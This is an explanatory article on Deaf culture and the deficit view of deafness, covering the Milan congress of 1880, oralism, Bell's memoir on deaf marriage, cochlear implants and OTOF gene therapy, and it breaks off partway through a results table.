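# Deaf Culture and the View of Deafness as a Deficit

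## Deafness, sign languages and the choices in dispute

Deaf culture is the shared language, customs, institutions and history of people who use a sign language and consider themselves members of its community. Most hearing people think of deafness as a disability, but many members of this community instead see themselves as a minority with its own language. Some of their preferences look strange to outsiders. They would rather sign than speak, some turn down devices that would give them partial hearing, and some hope that their children will be deaf. For more than a century, most hearing teachers and doctors regarded such preferences as mistakes made by people who did not know what they lacked or had come to accept lacking it.

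### Degrees of hearing loss

Audiologists test hearing by playing pure tones and noting the faintest one a person can detect at each pitch. They give the result in decibels (dB) of hearing level, where zero is about the faintest sound a healthy young adult can hear and a higher number means worse hearing. The scale is logarithmic, so a tone at 60 dB carries a thousand times the power of one at 30 dB. The grade of hearing loss is based on the average result at four pitches that matter for speech, usually in the better ear. *Hearing loss grades and the International classification of functioning, disability and health* (Olusanya, Davis and Hoffman, 2019) recommended the grades below, which an expert group had developed for the Global Burden of Disease study.

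| Grade | Threshold in the better ear | In a quiet place | In a noisy place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | under 20 dB | good or excellent hearing | rarely any trouble with conversation |
| Mild | 20 to 34.9 dB | no problem hearing what people say | may have real difficulty following |
| Moderate | 35 to 49.9 dB | may have difficulty hearing a normal voice | difficulty hearing and taking part |
| Moderately severe | 50 to 64.9 dB | can hear loud speech | great difficulty |
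| Severe | 65 to 79.9 dB | can hear loud speech directly in the ear | very great difficulty |
| Profound | 80 to 94.9 dB | great difficulty hearing | hears no speech |
| Complete | 95 dB or more | hears no speech or loud sounds | hears no speech or sound |

These lines are partly a matter of convention. The World Health Organization (WHO) used to call a hearing loss "disabling" above 40 dB in adults and above 30 dB in children, but its fact sheet *Deafness and hearing loss* (2025) uses a single threshold of 35 dB. Olusanya and colleagues suggested dropping the word "disabling" because clinicians do not routinely apply it to other impairments. Mitchell and Karchmer note in *Demographic and Achievement Characteristics of Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Students* that the United States has a legal threshold for blindness but not for deafness, and schools there count the pupils whose hearing loss affects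 their education enough to need special services.

By WHO's threshold, 430 million people have disabling hearing loss, including 34 million children. More than a quarter of people over sixty have it. The typical person with hearing loss is therefore an older adult who heard normally for decades and has little connection to Deaf culture.

The age at which a person loses hearing matters as much as how much they lose. Specialists distinguish prelingual loss, which occurs before a child has learned a language, from postlingual loss, which occurs after. Someone who goes deaf at fifty still knows English but has to find new ways of using it with people who speak, and usually experiences deafness as a loss. A child born deaf has no hearing to remember, but may not be able to follow the language spoken at home, and may not be given another. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA),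 the professional body for audiologists and speech therapists, uses "language deprivation" for the harm to thinking, social life and literacy that can follow when a child lacks full access to any language in the early years.

### deaf and Deaf

Writers often use lower-case "deaf" for anyone with a severe or profound hearing loss and capitalized "Deaf" for people who use a sign language and belong to its community. The demographer Ross Mitchell (2016), in *Demographics for Deaf Education*, sums up the contrast as "sound and status vs. language and cultural identity". A retired engineer who can no longer follow a telephone call and knows no signs is deaf. A woman with a moderate loss who grew up signing at a school for the deaf and edits its alumni newsletter may well be Deaf, though she hears more than he does.

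According to *Hearing children of Deaf parents*, a study of families in which hearing children interpret for their parents, whether someone is Deaf depends on how far they identify with the Deaf community. An audiogram therefore cannot show who is Deaf. Even hearing people can be close to the community. Many children of deaf adults (CODAs) learn to sign before they start school and feel that they fit neither the hearing world nor the Deaf one.

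Confusing the two senses produces inaccurate figures. When Mitchell and his colleagues looked for the source of popular estimates of how many Americans use American Sign Language (ASL), they found that people had mistaken the number with a hearing loss for the number who sign. This grossly inflated the signing population and left out hearing signers, who are a sizeable minority of it.

Terminology varies. Lomas, Guardino and Tibbitt (2024), in *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Students*, use "deaf" to include people who are hard of hearing or deafblind. *The Silent Garden*, a handbook from Gallaudet University Press, lists the older terms "hearing impaired" and "deaf-mute" as dated and even offensive, but "hearing impairment" remains the official category for deaf and hard-of-hearing pupils in American special education.

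### Deaf children of hearing parents

Most minority languages pass from parents to children, but sign languages mostly cannot, because deaf children seldom have deaf parents. Mitchell and Karchmer (2004), in *Chasing the mythical ten percent*, used Gallaudet University's Annual Survey of Deaf and Hard of Hearing Children and Youth, which collected data from schools across the United States. In the 1999–2000 returns, fewer than five per cent of deaf and hard-of-hearing pupils in special education had a parent recorded as deaf. Writers on deafness had long repeated that ten per cent of deaf children had deaf parents.

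A companion paper, *When Parents Are Deaf Versus Hard of Hearing* (2004), reports that nearly as many pupils had a hard-of-hearing parent as had a deaf one. Together, the two results leave more than nine pupils in ten with no parent known to have a hearing loss. Many accounts give a rounder figure. ASHA and Lillo-Martin (2021), in *Family ASL*, both put the share born to hearing parents at about 95 per cent and cite Mitchell and Karchmer. That figure is closer to the share of children without a deaf parent than to the share whose parents both hear, but the difference is too small to affect what follows.

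The survey was not a random sample, and it often missed pupils who were the only deaf child in an ordinary school. Mitchell notes that these pupils were more often hard of hearing than deaf. Pupils with deaf parents tend to be in signing programmes, which the survey reached more easily. The true share with a deaf parent is therefore probably a little lower still.

*What about school aged children?*, a Stanford University course page, cites another set of Gallaudet figures for the same school year that shows what this means at home. Of 43,861 deaf and hard-of-hearing pupils, 70 per cent did not regularly sign with their families. Only a third of the pupils were profoundly deaf, so many of those who did not regularly sign at home must have been able to follow speech to some degree. The figure therefore does not measure how many children were cut off from conversation, but it does show how rarely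 deaf children learn a sign language at home.

Deaf culture has passed mostly between children, and through schools. Traditionally this happened at residential schools for the deaf, where a six-year-old from a hearing family arrived with a few home-made gestures and learned to sign from older pupils in the dormitory. The few children with deaf parents had a disproportionate influence because they arrived already fluent. Mitchell calls schools and other programmes that teach in sign one of the central common experiences from which Deaf communities form.

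A 1975 US federal law gave disabled children the right to schooling in the "least restrictive environment", which in practice usually meant an ordinary school. Mitchell and Karchmer report that by the late 2000s, the share of deaf and hard-of-hearing pupils in special residential or day schools was less than half of what it had been in 1975. Over 80 per cent of pupils in these special schools have a severe or profound hearing loss, compared with about 30 per cent of those in regular classes. According to survey figures that ASHA cites, more than half of deaf and hard-of-hearing pupils across all settings learned through spoken language alone, about 15 per cent through sign alone and 13 per cent through both.

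### What a sign language is

People produce sign languages with the hands, face and upper body and take them in by eye. The major ones developed naturally wherever enough deaf people met, so there are many of them, and they do not follow the borders of spoken languages. American Sign Language (ASL) owes much to French Sign Language, which the deaf teacher Laurent Clerc brought to the United States in 1816. A signer from London will not understand ASL, although Britain and the United States share English as a spoken language. Teachers have also invented codes that put signs into English word order. These codes represent English, while ASL is a separate language with its own grammar.

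Until the middle of the twentieth century, most scholars, and a good many signers, saw signing as pantomime or a broken form of English. William Stokoe, a hearing professor of English at Gallaudet, did the most to change this. In *Sign Language Structure* (1960), he analyzed signing the way linguists of the time analyzed an unfamiliar spoken language, by looking for the smallest parts that distinguish one word from another. In English, "pat" and "bat" differ by a single sound that means nothing on its own. Stokoe argued that signs divide in a similar way, into a handshape, a location on or near the body, and a movement.

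A signer, like a speaker, can build a very large vocabulary from a small stock of parts that have no meaning by themselves. The ASL signs for "summer", "ugly" and "dry", for example, have the same handshape and movement and differ only in location. In all three, the signer draws an extended index finger sideways across the face while bending it into a hook. At the forehead this means "summer", under the nose it means "ugly", and at the chin it means "dry". Nothing about a forehead suggests summer, any more than the sound "p" suggests patting. A mime's gestures, by contrast, have to resemble the things they stand for.

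Later linguists added parts to Stokoe's three, such as the direction the palm faces, and worked out much of the grammar. The ASL verb "give" moves from the point in space that stands for the giver to the point that stands for the receiver, so one movement shows who gave to whom. Raising the eyebrows throughout a sentence makes it a yes-or-no question. Deaf children of deaf parents also go through the same steps in learning ASL as hearing children do in learning to talk, a finding by Elissa Newport and Richard Meier that Galvan relies on in *The Acquisition of American Sign Language by Deaf Children*.

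Linguists no longer dispute that sign languages are full languages. This refutes the old argument that signing is too limited for thinking or learning, but it does not settle which language a particular deaf child should learn first, or whether hearing is better than being deaf.

### Two views of deafness

On the deficit view, deafness is a harmful lack of a normal function that people should prevent, treat or compensate for. WHO writes about hearing loss largely in these terms. It estimates that public health measures could prevent nearly 60 per cent of hearing loss in children, and that unaddressed hearing loss costs almost a trillion US dollars a year. People can hold this view without opposing sign language, and WHO lists training in signing as a form of rehabilitation, along with implants and speech therapy. But many who held the view did oppose sign language, including the hearing educators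 who voted at a congress in Milan in 1880 to replace signs with speech in deaf schooling.

On the cultural view, Deaf people are a linguistic and cultural minority, and their main disadvantages come from how the hearing majority has arranged things. Mitchell separates two strands of this view. The social strand concerns barriers, such as an uncaptioned video or an office partition that blocks a deaf worker's view of colleagues. The other strand concerns community. Where everyone signs, people set up rooms, technology and conversation around sight, and nobody needs an accommodation. Deaf activists have usually drawn on both.

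Mitchell observes that people on all sides accept that a deaf person's hearing is limited and that this affects how the person lives and learns. They disagree about whether the limit is a misfortune in itself, and about how much of the remedy lies in changing the person.

### Three preferences

The argument between them is sharpest over three preferences, which are common among Deaf people though by no means universal:

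- to sign, and to be taught in sign
- to decline a cochlear implant (a surgically placed device that stimulates the hearing nerve directly), for oneself or for one's child
- to want a deaf child

The disputed choices differ a good deal in who lives with the result, but people tend to accept or reject them together, as if each followed from the same belief about deafness.

An adult who prefers signing bears most of the consequences personally, but parents and officials choose a child's school language, and the child lives with their choice. The same difference applies to implants. A Deaf adult who declines one is refusing surgery on her own head, while parents who accept or decline one are deciding for a child too young to have an opinion. Few parents faced this decision a generation ago. Mitchell and Karchmer report that 5.4 per cent of deaf and hard-of-hearing pupils had an implant in 1999–2000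 and 13.7 per cent in 2007–08. Deaf opinion has also changed. *Children with cochlear implants* (2004), an article in a journal for ear, nose and throat surgeons, described opposition within the deaf community to implanting children as giving way to a view of the implant as one possibility among several.

Wanting a deaf child is a different matter, because the child does not yet exist. For most of history, parents could only hope for a deaf child, and the hope usually went unfulfilled. *Deaf-Mutes and Consanguineous Marriages*, an 1887 note that drew on returns from the United States, recorded that most children of deaf parents could hear. Among 162 deaf people who had married hearing partners, the 55 with deaf relatives had 15 deaf children between them, while the other 107 had only one in total. The total number of children these couples had is not given, so the rates cannot be calculated,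 but the difference is consistent with what geneticists now know about inherited deafness running in particular families. Parents today can look for a sperm donor with a family history of deafness or, where clinics and the law allow it, test embryos and choose among them.

Someone can therefore accept one of these preferences and reject another without contradiction. A doctor who regards deafness as a misfortune may still want every deaf child to learn to sign, because children can understand signs when they cannot understand speech. A family can choose an implant and a signing school for the same daughter. A Deaf man who would never have the operation himself might agree to it for his son, and a Deaf woman who does not consider her own deafness a misfortune might still feel that she should not choose deafness for someone else.

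## The oralist position: speech as the way into society

Hearing educators tried to change the preference for signing long before surgeons could offer deaf children implants. They promoted oralism, the teaching of deaf children through speech and lip-reading without sign language. Pupils learned to form each sound with the tongue, lips and breath and to recognize it on other people's faces. Teachers then used speech, supported by writing, to teach every other subject. Nineteenth-century teachers called this the German method, after Samuel Heinicke's school in Leipzig, and called teaching in signs the French method, after the school that the Abbé Charles-Michel de l'Épée had opened in Paris around 1760.

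### The case for speech

Oralists thought signing schools were sending deaf people into a society where they could talk to few others. Susanna Hull, who ran a private school for deaf children in London, put this to the Milan congress of 1880. She argued that people who could speak and read lips could converse with anyone, while signers could talk only with the few who had learned to sign. She cared most about the effect on signers' religious life. Edward Miner Gallaudet quoted her paper in *The Milan Convention* (1881) to attack it, but her worry was reasonable. There were about 1,500 hearing Americans for every deaf one, and a signer could spend a week in shops, workplaces and churches without meeting anyone who understood signs.

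That ratio comes from Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone and the most careful oralist writer of the period. In *Memoir upon the formation of a deaf variety of the human race* (1883), he was as concerned about English as about speech. He held that people make a language their own only by using it constantly, without translation. In most American schools for the deaf, teachers explained things in signs and taught English as a school exercise, much as hearing schools taught French. As a result, Bell said, the pupils thought in signs, wrote English with a foreigner's mistakes, and often could not understand newspaper editorials or political speeches. He proposed using English with deaf children all day. A person could accept this argument for immersion without thinking that signs are inferior to words.

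A deaf child cannot be immersed in speech the way a hearing child is. Bell himself said that lip-reading requires a trained eye, knowledge of which words look the same on the lips (as "pat" and "bat" do), and enough English to tell from the context which one the speaker meant. A child born deaf starts without any English. Paddy Ladd, a deaf social worker and writer, called this a vicious circle and estimated that lip-reading is at least 75 per cent guesswork. Bell thought teachers could solve this problem by connecting written words directly with things and ideas until the child was familiar with English, and then adding lip-reading.

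Oralists' practical reason for excluding signs altogether was that signs were easier. Iain Hutchison, in *Oralism*, a history of Scottish deaf schools in this period, quotes the historian Olive Checkland on what happened when teachers tried to teach both speech and finger-spelling, in which each letter has its own handshape. Finger-spelling brought quick results, while speech was "heartbreakingly slow". Pupils who had learned finger-spelling rarely persevered with talking. A teacher who believed that speech was worth years of effort therefore had a motive for removing the alternative.

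Others objected to signs themselves. The Abbé Giulio Tarra, who headed one of Milan's two schools for deaf children, had taught religion in signs for many years. He stopped because he decided his pupils were picking up crude physical images instead of the abstract ideas he intended. "Speech is addressed to the intellect," he told the congress, "while gestures speak coarsely to the senses." Gallaudet answered that any master of sign language could express the highest religious ideas in it, and that Tarra must have been a beginner. Linguists since Stokoe have supported Gallaudet's claim about sign language. Tarra may still have been right about what his own pupils understood, if his signing was as poor as Gallaudet supposed.

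Speech also appealed because it seemed modern. Hutchison finds the records of Scottish schools full of the idea that the oral method stood for science and progress. He cites the historian Douglas Baynton, who wrote that for oralists "to be human was to speak."

### The Milan congress

The congress at which Hull and Tarra spoke ran from 6 to 11 September 1880, and its organizers wanted it to endorse the oral method. The Pereires, a family of rich Paris bankers, were descended from Jacob Rodrigues Pereire, who had taught deaf pupils to speak in eighteenth-century France. They financed a Pereire Society, which campaigned to have him recognized as the country's first teacher of the deaf and to have the oral method generally adopted. They also paid for an oral school in Paris. In 1878 the society had organized a smaller congress there, which Gallaudet University describes as an attempt to standardize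 deaf education around speech. Gallaudet counted 27 teachers at that meeting, 23 of them French. They appointed a committee of twelve, eleven of them from France, to arrange the next congress.

The committee chose Milan, where both schools for deaf children had switched from signs to speech about ten years earlier. Tarra, from one of these schools, became president of the congress, and Pasquale Fornari, a leading teacher at the other, became its secretary. Seven of the eight vice-presidents and vice-secretaries also favoured speech. Gallaudet counted 164 active members, of whom 87 came from Italy, 56 from France, eight from Britain, five from the United States and eight from other countries. The two Milan schools held 46 seats. The five Americans represented 51 schools with more than 6,000 pupils, which Gallaudet said was more than the other 159 members together represented.

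Very few of those present were deaf. The British Deaf History Society (BDHS) puts the number at one or two, and other accounts put it at three or four. Part of the difference may be that the count of four covers all of the roughly 256 people who attended, not only the 164 members. One of the deaf members was James Denison, who ran a school in Washington and came with the American delegation.

For two days before the congress opened, the Milan schools examined their pupils in public, and during the congress the organizers left half of each day free for members to visit the schools. A reporter for the London *Times* was impressed that teachers asked every question aloud and the children answered aloud, without signing. Gallaudet watched the same sessions and thought them worthless as evidence. The examiners followed a printed programme closely, and many children began answering before the question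 was finished. Teachers decided which pupils to question at length and which to pass over, and no outsider examined the pupils. The most serious problem was that nobody said which children had been born deaf and which had learned to talk before losing their hearing. Children who lost their hearing after learning to talk arrive at school already speaking, so a visitor who didn't know which children these were could not tell how much of the speech he heard had been taught by the school.

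The debate on teaching methods took three days, and Tarra spoke for more than two hours on two of them. A paper in favour of combining signs and speech, by the Belgian churchman Monseigneur De Haerne, never reached the floor. The members then adopted two resolutions that have been famous among Deaf people ever since:

- The first declared that speech had an "incontestable superiority" over signs, both for restoring deaf people to society and for giving them a command of language, and that schools should therefore prefer it.
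- The second declared that using signs and speech at the same time harmed speech, lip-reading and "precision of ideas", and that schools should therefore prefer the pure oral method.

A school could have accepted the first and gone on using signs as an aid. The second removed that option.

Both resolutions passed by very large margins, though the records do not quite agree on the counts. Most accounts give the votes as 160 to 4 on the first and 150 to 16 on the second, but the second vote adds up to 166, two more than the membership. Gallaudet wrote that the only opponents were the American delegates and Richard Elliott, headmaster of the old London institution, which would make six if all the Americans voted.

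It is unclear how much the margin meant. Gallaudet compared the congress to a party convention. He had just lost, and it shows in his account, but the details support his comparison. Many of the French members belonged to a Catholic teaching order, the Brothers of St Gabriel. Several of them told colleagues in private that schools could not do without signs, but none of the brothers voted against the pure oral method. Near the end of the debate, one of the order's inspectors announced that he had converted to the method and thanked Eugène Pereire, who had paid for the brothers' journey.

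The organizers did pack the congress in favour of the oral method, but it was less out of step with European practice than Gallaudet's account suggests. An 1882 count in Bell's memoir put 12,662 of 19,318 deaf pupils outside the United States, about two-thirds, in purely oral schools. Few schools could have changed over in the two years since Milan, so most of these must have been oral before the congress.

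### Why "ban" is only roughly right

The congress was a meeting of teachers with no power over any school or government, and its members declared what schools ought to prefer. Modern summaries often say that it banned sign language. RIT's *Milan Resolution 1880*, a guide for students at the Rochester Institute of Technology, uses the word, and so does BDHS, which extends the ban to schools throughout the world.

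They also expected the change to take years. The eighth and last resolution recommended that a school changing to speech start with its newest pupils. The school would teach these children completely apart from the older pupils, so that they would not pick up signs from them. It would go on teaching the older pupils in signs until they left, and would add another speaking class each year. Since another resolution called for at least seven years of schooling, a school that followed the plan would have kept some signing classes until late in the 1880s.

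Members conceded during the debate that even teachers using the "pure" oral method might use "natural signs", meaning gestures that hearing people also understand, with beginners. Fornari tried to get a limit on these signs written into a resolution, but the stricter oralists refused because any mention of signs would have contradicted the word "pure" in their method's name.

The word "ban" fits the schools that adopted the method better than it fits the congress. Hutchison makes this distinction, writing that the congress only gave speech a "preference", but that its way of achieving this "effectively banned sign language". By 1886 the Edinburgh Institution reported that it forbade signing in the schoolroom and discouraged it at all times. It used finger-spelling and writing to teach pupils who failed at speech, which it called the "Silent (not Sign) System", so even they did not get lessons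 in sign.

### The case for the combined method

Gallaudet, who led the opposition at Milan, ran the college for deaf students in Washington that now bears his family's name. His mother was deaf and signed. He argued for the combined method, which uses signs and adds speech lessons for pupils who can benefit from them. He did not object to purely oral schools, as long as there were other schools for children who could not succeed in them.

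Gallaudet's main argument was that a large proportion of deaf children would never speak or lip-read well, and he found support in a paper by an oralist, Arthur Kinsey. Kinsey trained teachers for oral schools at a college in Ealing, near London, and voted for the pure oral method. In the paper, which he had prepared for the congress, he proposed teaching the "simply deaf" by speech and sending to signing schools those who also had poor eyesight, a weak constitution, malformed vocal organs or "defective brain power". Years of effort, he wrote, would give such children only a little speech of doubtful value. Gallaudet pointed out that this list could cover many children if a teacher included the short-sighted, the slow to learn and those who often had sore throats. He added that some of the best speech teachers in Europe thought the children who could not succeed outnumbered those who could.

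He also made an argument about money and time. He admitted that speech was the better method for pupils who had the ability, if they had plenty of teachers and a long schooling. But he thought they would learn more of practical use through signs if they had only four or five years of school and one teacher for every twenty or more children.

Gallaudet also argued that signers were not cut off from hearing people, because signing schools taught them to read and write. He gave the example of a man of about forty from Natick, Massachusetts, who was born deaf, spent six years at the signing school in Hartford, and never learned to speak. The man had worked in a shoe factory for eighteen years, earned good wages and had many hearing friends, some of whom had learned to fingerspell to talk to him. He and Gallaudet conversed in writing, and the man said that he thought in words. Gallaudet printed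 his answers, which are in good English with a few slips.

One successful man, picked by an advocate, is weak evidence about the average pupil. The Milan examinations had the same fault, and neither Gallaudet nor the oralists he quoted compared similar children taught in the two ways. Gallaudet also conceded that the man would have gained by learning to speak as well, if there had been time. He largely shared the oralists' aims. He judged methods by how well pupils learned English and made their way among hearing people, and he defended signs as the better means for many pupils. Nothing he said at Milan contradicted the view that deafness is a misfortune.

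### Bell on deaf marriage

Bell did not attend the Milan congress, but three years later he gave the oralists a new argument in a memoir he read to the US National Academy of Sciences in November 1883. He began by noting that breeders produce new varieties of animal by mating those with the same trait. Nobody can dictate whom people marry, so it was hard to know whether the same would happen in humans. Bell thought he had found a natural test, because deaf Americans usually married one another. He argued that if deafness was hereditary and such marriages continued, they would produce a "deaf variety of the human race" after some generations.

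Bell searched school registers for evidence of heredity. Among 2,106 pupils admitted to the Hartford school between 1817 and 1877, eleven had the surname Lovejoy and seven the surname Derby, both uncommon names. The more direct evidence was that 693 of the pupils, about a third, had deaf relatives on record.

Bell then asked how one would produce a deaf race, and answered that the United States was doing nearly everything required. Deaf children lived together in institutions, and as adults they held reunions and conventions and ran their own newspapers. Above all, they thought in a language that their hearing neighbours did not know. Hull regretted that signers kept to themselves because it narrowed their lives, but Bell saw it as a danger to the population.

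Bell considered outlawing deaf marriages but concluded that it was doubtful whether legislation would be advisable, though later writers sometimes remember him as wanting a ban. He wrote that a law against marriage between people born deaf would be hard to enforce because nobody could prove when a person's deafness began. A law covering families with more than one deaf member, including their hearing relatives, seemed to him more workable, but he thought the data did not yet justify it. He also thought a complete prohibition might only lead deaf couples to live together unmarried.

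He recommended removing the causes of deaf people's preference for one another. He wanted small day classes in ordinary public schools to replace large institutions, so that deaf children would stay at home among hearing people. They could join hearing pupils for lessons that depend mainly on the eye, such as drawing, writing and arithmetic on the blackboard. He calculated that, at the $223 a year an institution spent on each pupil, three or four deaf children would bring in enough money to pay a special teacher. Every deaf child would learn to speak and read lips. Schools would avoid hiring deaf teachers, whom he counted among the influences "favorable to the formation of a deaf race".

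The hereditary part of Bell's argument was weak even on his own figures. Of the 2,106 Hartford pupils, 593 had a deaf brother or sister but only 47 had a deaf parent, so most of the families in which deafness recurred had hearing parents. Bell could answer that marriages between deaf people had been common for only about fifty years. But his memoir also describes a plan among deaf Americans to found a community of their own, and says its supporters were troubled by the objection that most of their children would be able to hear and speak, so the land would soon belong to hearing people. According to the National Deaf Life Museum's *A Deaf Variety of the Human Race*, other researchers soon countered Bell's evidence, but oralists kept repeating his warning for years.

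### What schools did next

News of the Milan resolutions travelled quickly. In New Zealand, Van Asch, who ran an institution for deaf pupils, enclosed the congress's official report on methods with his own report to the Minister of Education. Schools varied greatly in how far they changed. Bell's appendix gives American figures for May 1883, and Hutchison gives a count for England and Scotland in 1895.

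| Pupils | Taught through speech | Combined | Signs or finger-spelling, no speech lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1883 | 14% | 18% | 68% |
| England, 1895 | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| Scotland, 1895 | 16% | 64% | 20% |

The middle column covers different teaching methods. The American pupils in it attended signing schools and had occasional speech lessons. In Scotland, "combined" could mean speech, writing and finger-spelling with very little signing. The headmaster of Donaldson's Hospital in Edinburgh told a royal commission in 1889 that his teachers used signs only when they had to.

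The United States moved towards the English pattern later. By the middle of the twentieth century about 80 per cent of its secondary schools for the deaf used the oral method exclusively. Gallaudet's college taught in signs throughout.

Deaf teachers lost their place along with signing. In 1883, 154 of the 481 teachers in American schools for the deaf, or 32 per cent, were themselves deaf. A teacher who cannot hear a pupil's voice cannot easily correct it, so oral schools had little use for them, and hearing teachers who could not sign gradually took over. BDHS overstates this when it says that the delegates went home from Milan and dismissed all the deaf teachers. In Dundee, the deaf founder of the local institution gave up the headship in 1880, and another deaf man, James Barland, succeeded him. However, the local school board was dissatisfied with the institution and opened its own oral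 class in 1885. A deaf teacher was often the first deaf adult that a deaf child of hearing parents had met, and in an oral school the child might not meet one at all.

Scotland offers the best evidence of what happened when willing teachers tried the oral method on ordinary pupils. None of its five residential institutions had sent anyone to Milan, and several had begun teaching speech before the congress met. The Glasgow Institution began in 1877 and within two years was teaching three-quarters of its 117 pupils orally. By 1879 the headmaster, a keen supporter, had found that older children made slow progress and that the method took eight or nine years. In 1881 the directors wrote that they had "very grave doubts" about giving up signs, since most of their pupils came from poor families who could not spare a child for so long. By 1886 they had settled on the combined method.

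The Aberdeen school sent its headmaster, Alexander Pender, to study the oral method at Ealing in 1883. He found thirteen boys, three male teachers and four female students there. The school's pupils included a nobleman's daughter and the children of a banker and a brewer. He concluded that the system was too expensive for working people but tried it anyway, asking his governors for a hand mirror, an instrument for guiding the tongue, and bladders for the children to blow up to strengthen their lungs. Twenty years later he was still unsure and wrote to other schools for their opinions.

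The reply from Edinburgh carries particular weight because Edward Illingworth, the headmaster, had been in charge when the institution forbade signing in class. In 1903 he wrote that great numbers of deaf children would never speak distinctly or lip-read with any accuracy, and that time spent trying to teach them to do so was wasted. He reported that only a small percentage of children born deaf learned to speak clearly, and that few of the pupils taught by speech alone relied on it after they left. The Milan delegates had declared the opposite in their sixth resolution. Illingworth also rejected their eighth, which recommended keeping new pupils apart. He wrote that separating these children and forbidding them to sign was "the essence of cruelty", because they knew no other language and would need years to learn one.

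Dundee's school board told Pender that speech was best and that it knew of only one former pupil who had taken up signing, though it admitted that it had no knowledge of the combined method. In 1896 a Glasgow committee that had consulted 41 experts in Britain, Germany, Italy and the United States found that speech was a real advantage to children who mastered it, but that few did. It also found that signs were of little use among hearing people who did not know them. The committee recommended keeping the combined method and teaching speech more systematically.

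Schools could also use the combined method in a way that damaged the reputation of signing. In 1914 the Aberdeen school board proposed to start every deaf child in its own oral class and send those who failed to the old institution, which taught by the combined method. The institution protested that it would become a dump for "incapables and undesirables". It had reason to worry, since the board's teacher thought that only two of some twenty pupils could not profit from speech.

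The school boards' approach eventually won. Pure oralism reached its height in Britain between 1945 and 1970, well after Illingworth's letter. In 1903, Donaldson's taught 86 of its 116 deaf pupils by the combined method, but it merged with the Edinburgh Institution in 1938 and abolished sign language. In his 1949 history of Scottish deaf education, Thomas Watson attributed the earlier hesitation to "the inertia of tradition".

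## The medical position: restore hearing early where it can be done

Oral teachers relied on lip-reading, but only about a third of the sounds of English are visible on the lips, according to the paediatrician John Lantos in *Ethics for the Pediatrician*, an account of the dispute over implants in children. In the second half of the twentieth century, surgeons began to offer a way of getting sound to the brain, which oral teachers had lacked. Many doctors share the oralists' aim of bringing deaf children into the majority's language. The poor results of oral schools do not prove these doctors wrong, because those schools taught children who could not hear their teachers.

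### How a cochlear implant works

In a hearing ear, sound shakes the eardrum, and three small bones pass the movement on to the fluid in the cochlea, a coiled tube in the inner ear. A membrane along the coil vibrates in different places for different pitches, with high ones near the entrance and low ones near the tip. Outer hair cells on this membrane amplify the movement, and inner hair cells turn it into signals in the auditory nerve. In most children born profoundly deaf, the fault lies in the cochlea and the nerve still works. A hearing aid only makes sound louder, which helps little if few hair cells can respond.

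A cochlear implant does the work of the hair cells electrically:

1. A microphone, usually worn behind the ear, picks up sound.
2. A processor splits the sound into bands by pitch and measures the strength of each band from moment to moment.
3. A transmitter on the scalp sends this information through the skin to a receiver that the surgeon has placed underneath.
4. The receiver sends pulses of current to a thin strip of electrodes inside the cochlea. Electrodes near the entrance carry the high bands and deeper ones carry the low bands.
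5. Nerve fibres near each electrode fire, and the brain gradually learns to interpret the pattern.

The first commercial implants had a single electrode and could not separate pitches in this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for adults in 1984 and approved implants for children over two in 1990. The minimum age has since fallen to between nine and twelve months.

Cochlear implants do not restore normal hearing. Current models have between 12 and 22 electrodes in place of roughly 3,500 inner hair cells, and the current from each electrode spreads to nerve fibres near the others. Users get the rhythm and broad shape of speech, which is often enough to follow one person in a quiet room, but little fine pitch detail. *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Liang, 2026), an FDA review of a rival treatment, lists background noise, music and locating sounds as common difficulties.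 Users are deaf when they take the processor off, and they have to keep it charged and dry. The implant also restricts the MRI scans they can have.

The patient is put under general anaesthetic, and the surgeon drills through the bone behind the ear, passing close to the nerve that moves the face. Serious complications are uncommon, but they include infection, injury to that nerve and, rarely, meningitis. Some patients have tinnitus or dizziness afterwards, and if the device fails, they need another operation. Surgery can also destroy any natural hearing left in the ear, which matters to a child who gets some use from a hearing aid but not to one who is completely deaf.

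After the operation, audiologists have to tune the device repeatedly, and the child needs years of speech therapy. Lantos cites a study from Cleveland in which poor children were as likely as richer ones to get an implant but had more complications and worse follow-up care.

### Why doctors want to operate in infancy

The hearing parts of the brain need sound to develop normally, and they adapt to it most easily in the first years of life. A woman who goes deaf at fifty can match a cochlear implant's signal to words she already knows. A man who was born deaf and gets his first implant at thirty usually becomes aware of sounds but understands little speech from them.

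Children born deaf do better the earlier they receive a cochlear implant. Sharma, Dorman and Spahr (2002) measured how quickly these children's brains responded to a speech sound. The brains of children implanted by about age three and a half responded at normal speed within months, while those of children implanted at seven or later generally did not. Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) found better speech perception and spoken language in children implanted before eighteen months.

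Researchers cannot ethically assign babies to early or late surgery at random, so these comparisons may partly reflect other differences between families. Those who obtain early surgery may also have better hospitals and more time for therapy, which could account for part of the benefit. These advantages cannot explain why adults who were born deaf gain so much less than adults who lost their hearing late. There is good evidence for a sensitive period, although its boundaries are less certain.

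The medical case for restoring hearing early concerns the period for developing hearing and speech. A deaf child can learn a sign language without any hearing, though this also works best when it starts early.

### Gene therapy for OTOF deafness

In one rare form of deafness, doctors can now repair the cause. Inner hair cells need a protein called otoferlin to release the chemical that signals to the auditory nerve. A child who inherits a faulty copy of the OTOF gene from each parent makes no working otoferlin. The child's inner hair cells are alive but send no signal to the nerve, while the outer hair cells amplify sound as usual. A newborn hearing test that checks only for the faint sounds outer hair cells emit will therefore miss the deafness, and parents may learn of it late.

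Otarmeni, a treatment made by Regeneron, uses harmless viruses to deliver a working gene. The gene is too long to fit in one virus, so Regeneron splits it between two, and the halves join inside the cell. A control sequence limits the gene's activity mainly to hair cells.

Regeneron's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026) instructs surgeons to reach the cochlea through the bone behind the ear, much as they would for an implant. They open a hole of up to a millimetre in one of the balance canals to let displaced fluid escape, and make another in the membrane at the cochlea's entrance. They then pump in about a twentieth of a teaspoon of liquid over 16 minutes. Each ear gets one dose.

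The FDA approved Otarmeni on 23 April 2026 based on one trial in 24 profoundly deaf children aged ten months to sixteen years. The trial had no control group, so the investigators relied on records of more than 200 untreated people with OTOF deafness, whose hearing did not improve with time. That is a reasonable comparison for a hearing test, because there is no natural recovery to mistake for an effect of the treatment.

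Twenty of the children had reached the 24-week assessment. Sixteen of them met the trial's target, an average hearing threshold of 70 dB or better. Five of the twelve assessed at 48 weeks had normal hearing.

| Average threshold | What the child can hear | At 24 weeks (of 20) | At 48 weeks (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 dB or better | loud speech | 16 | 10 |
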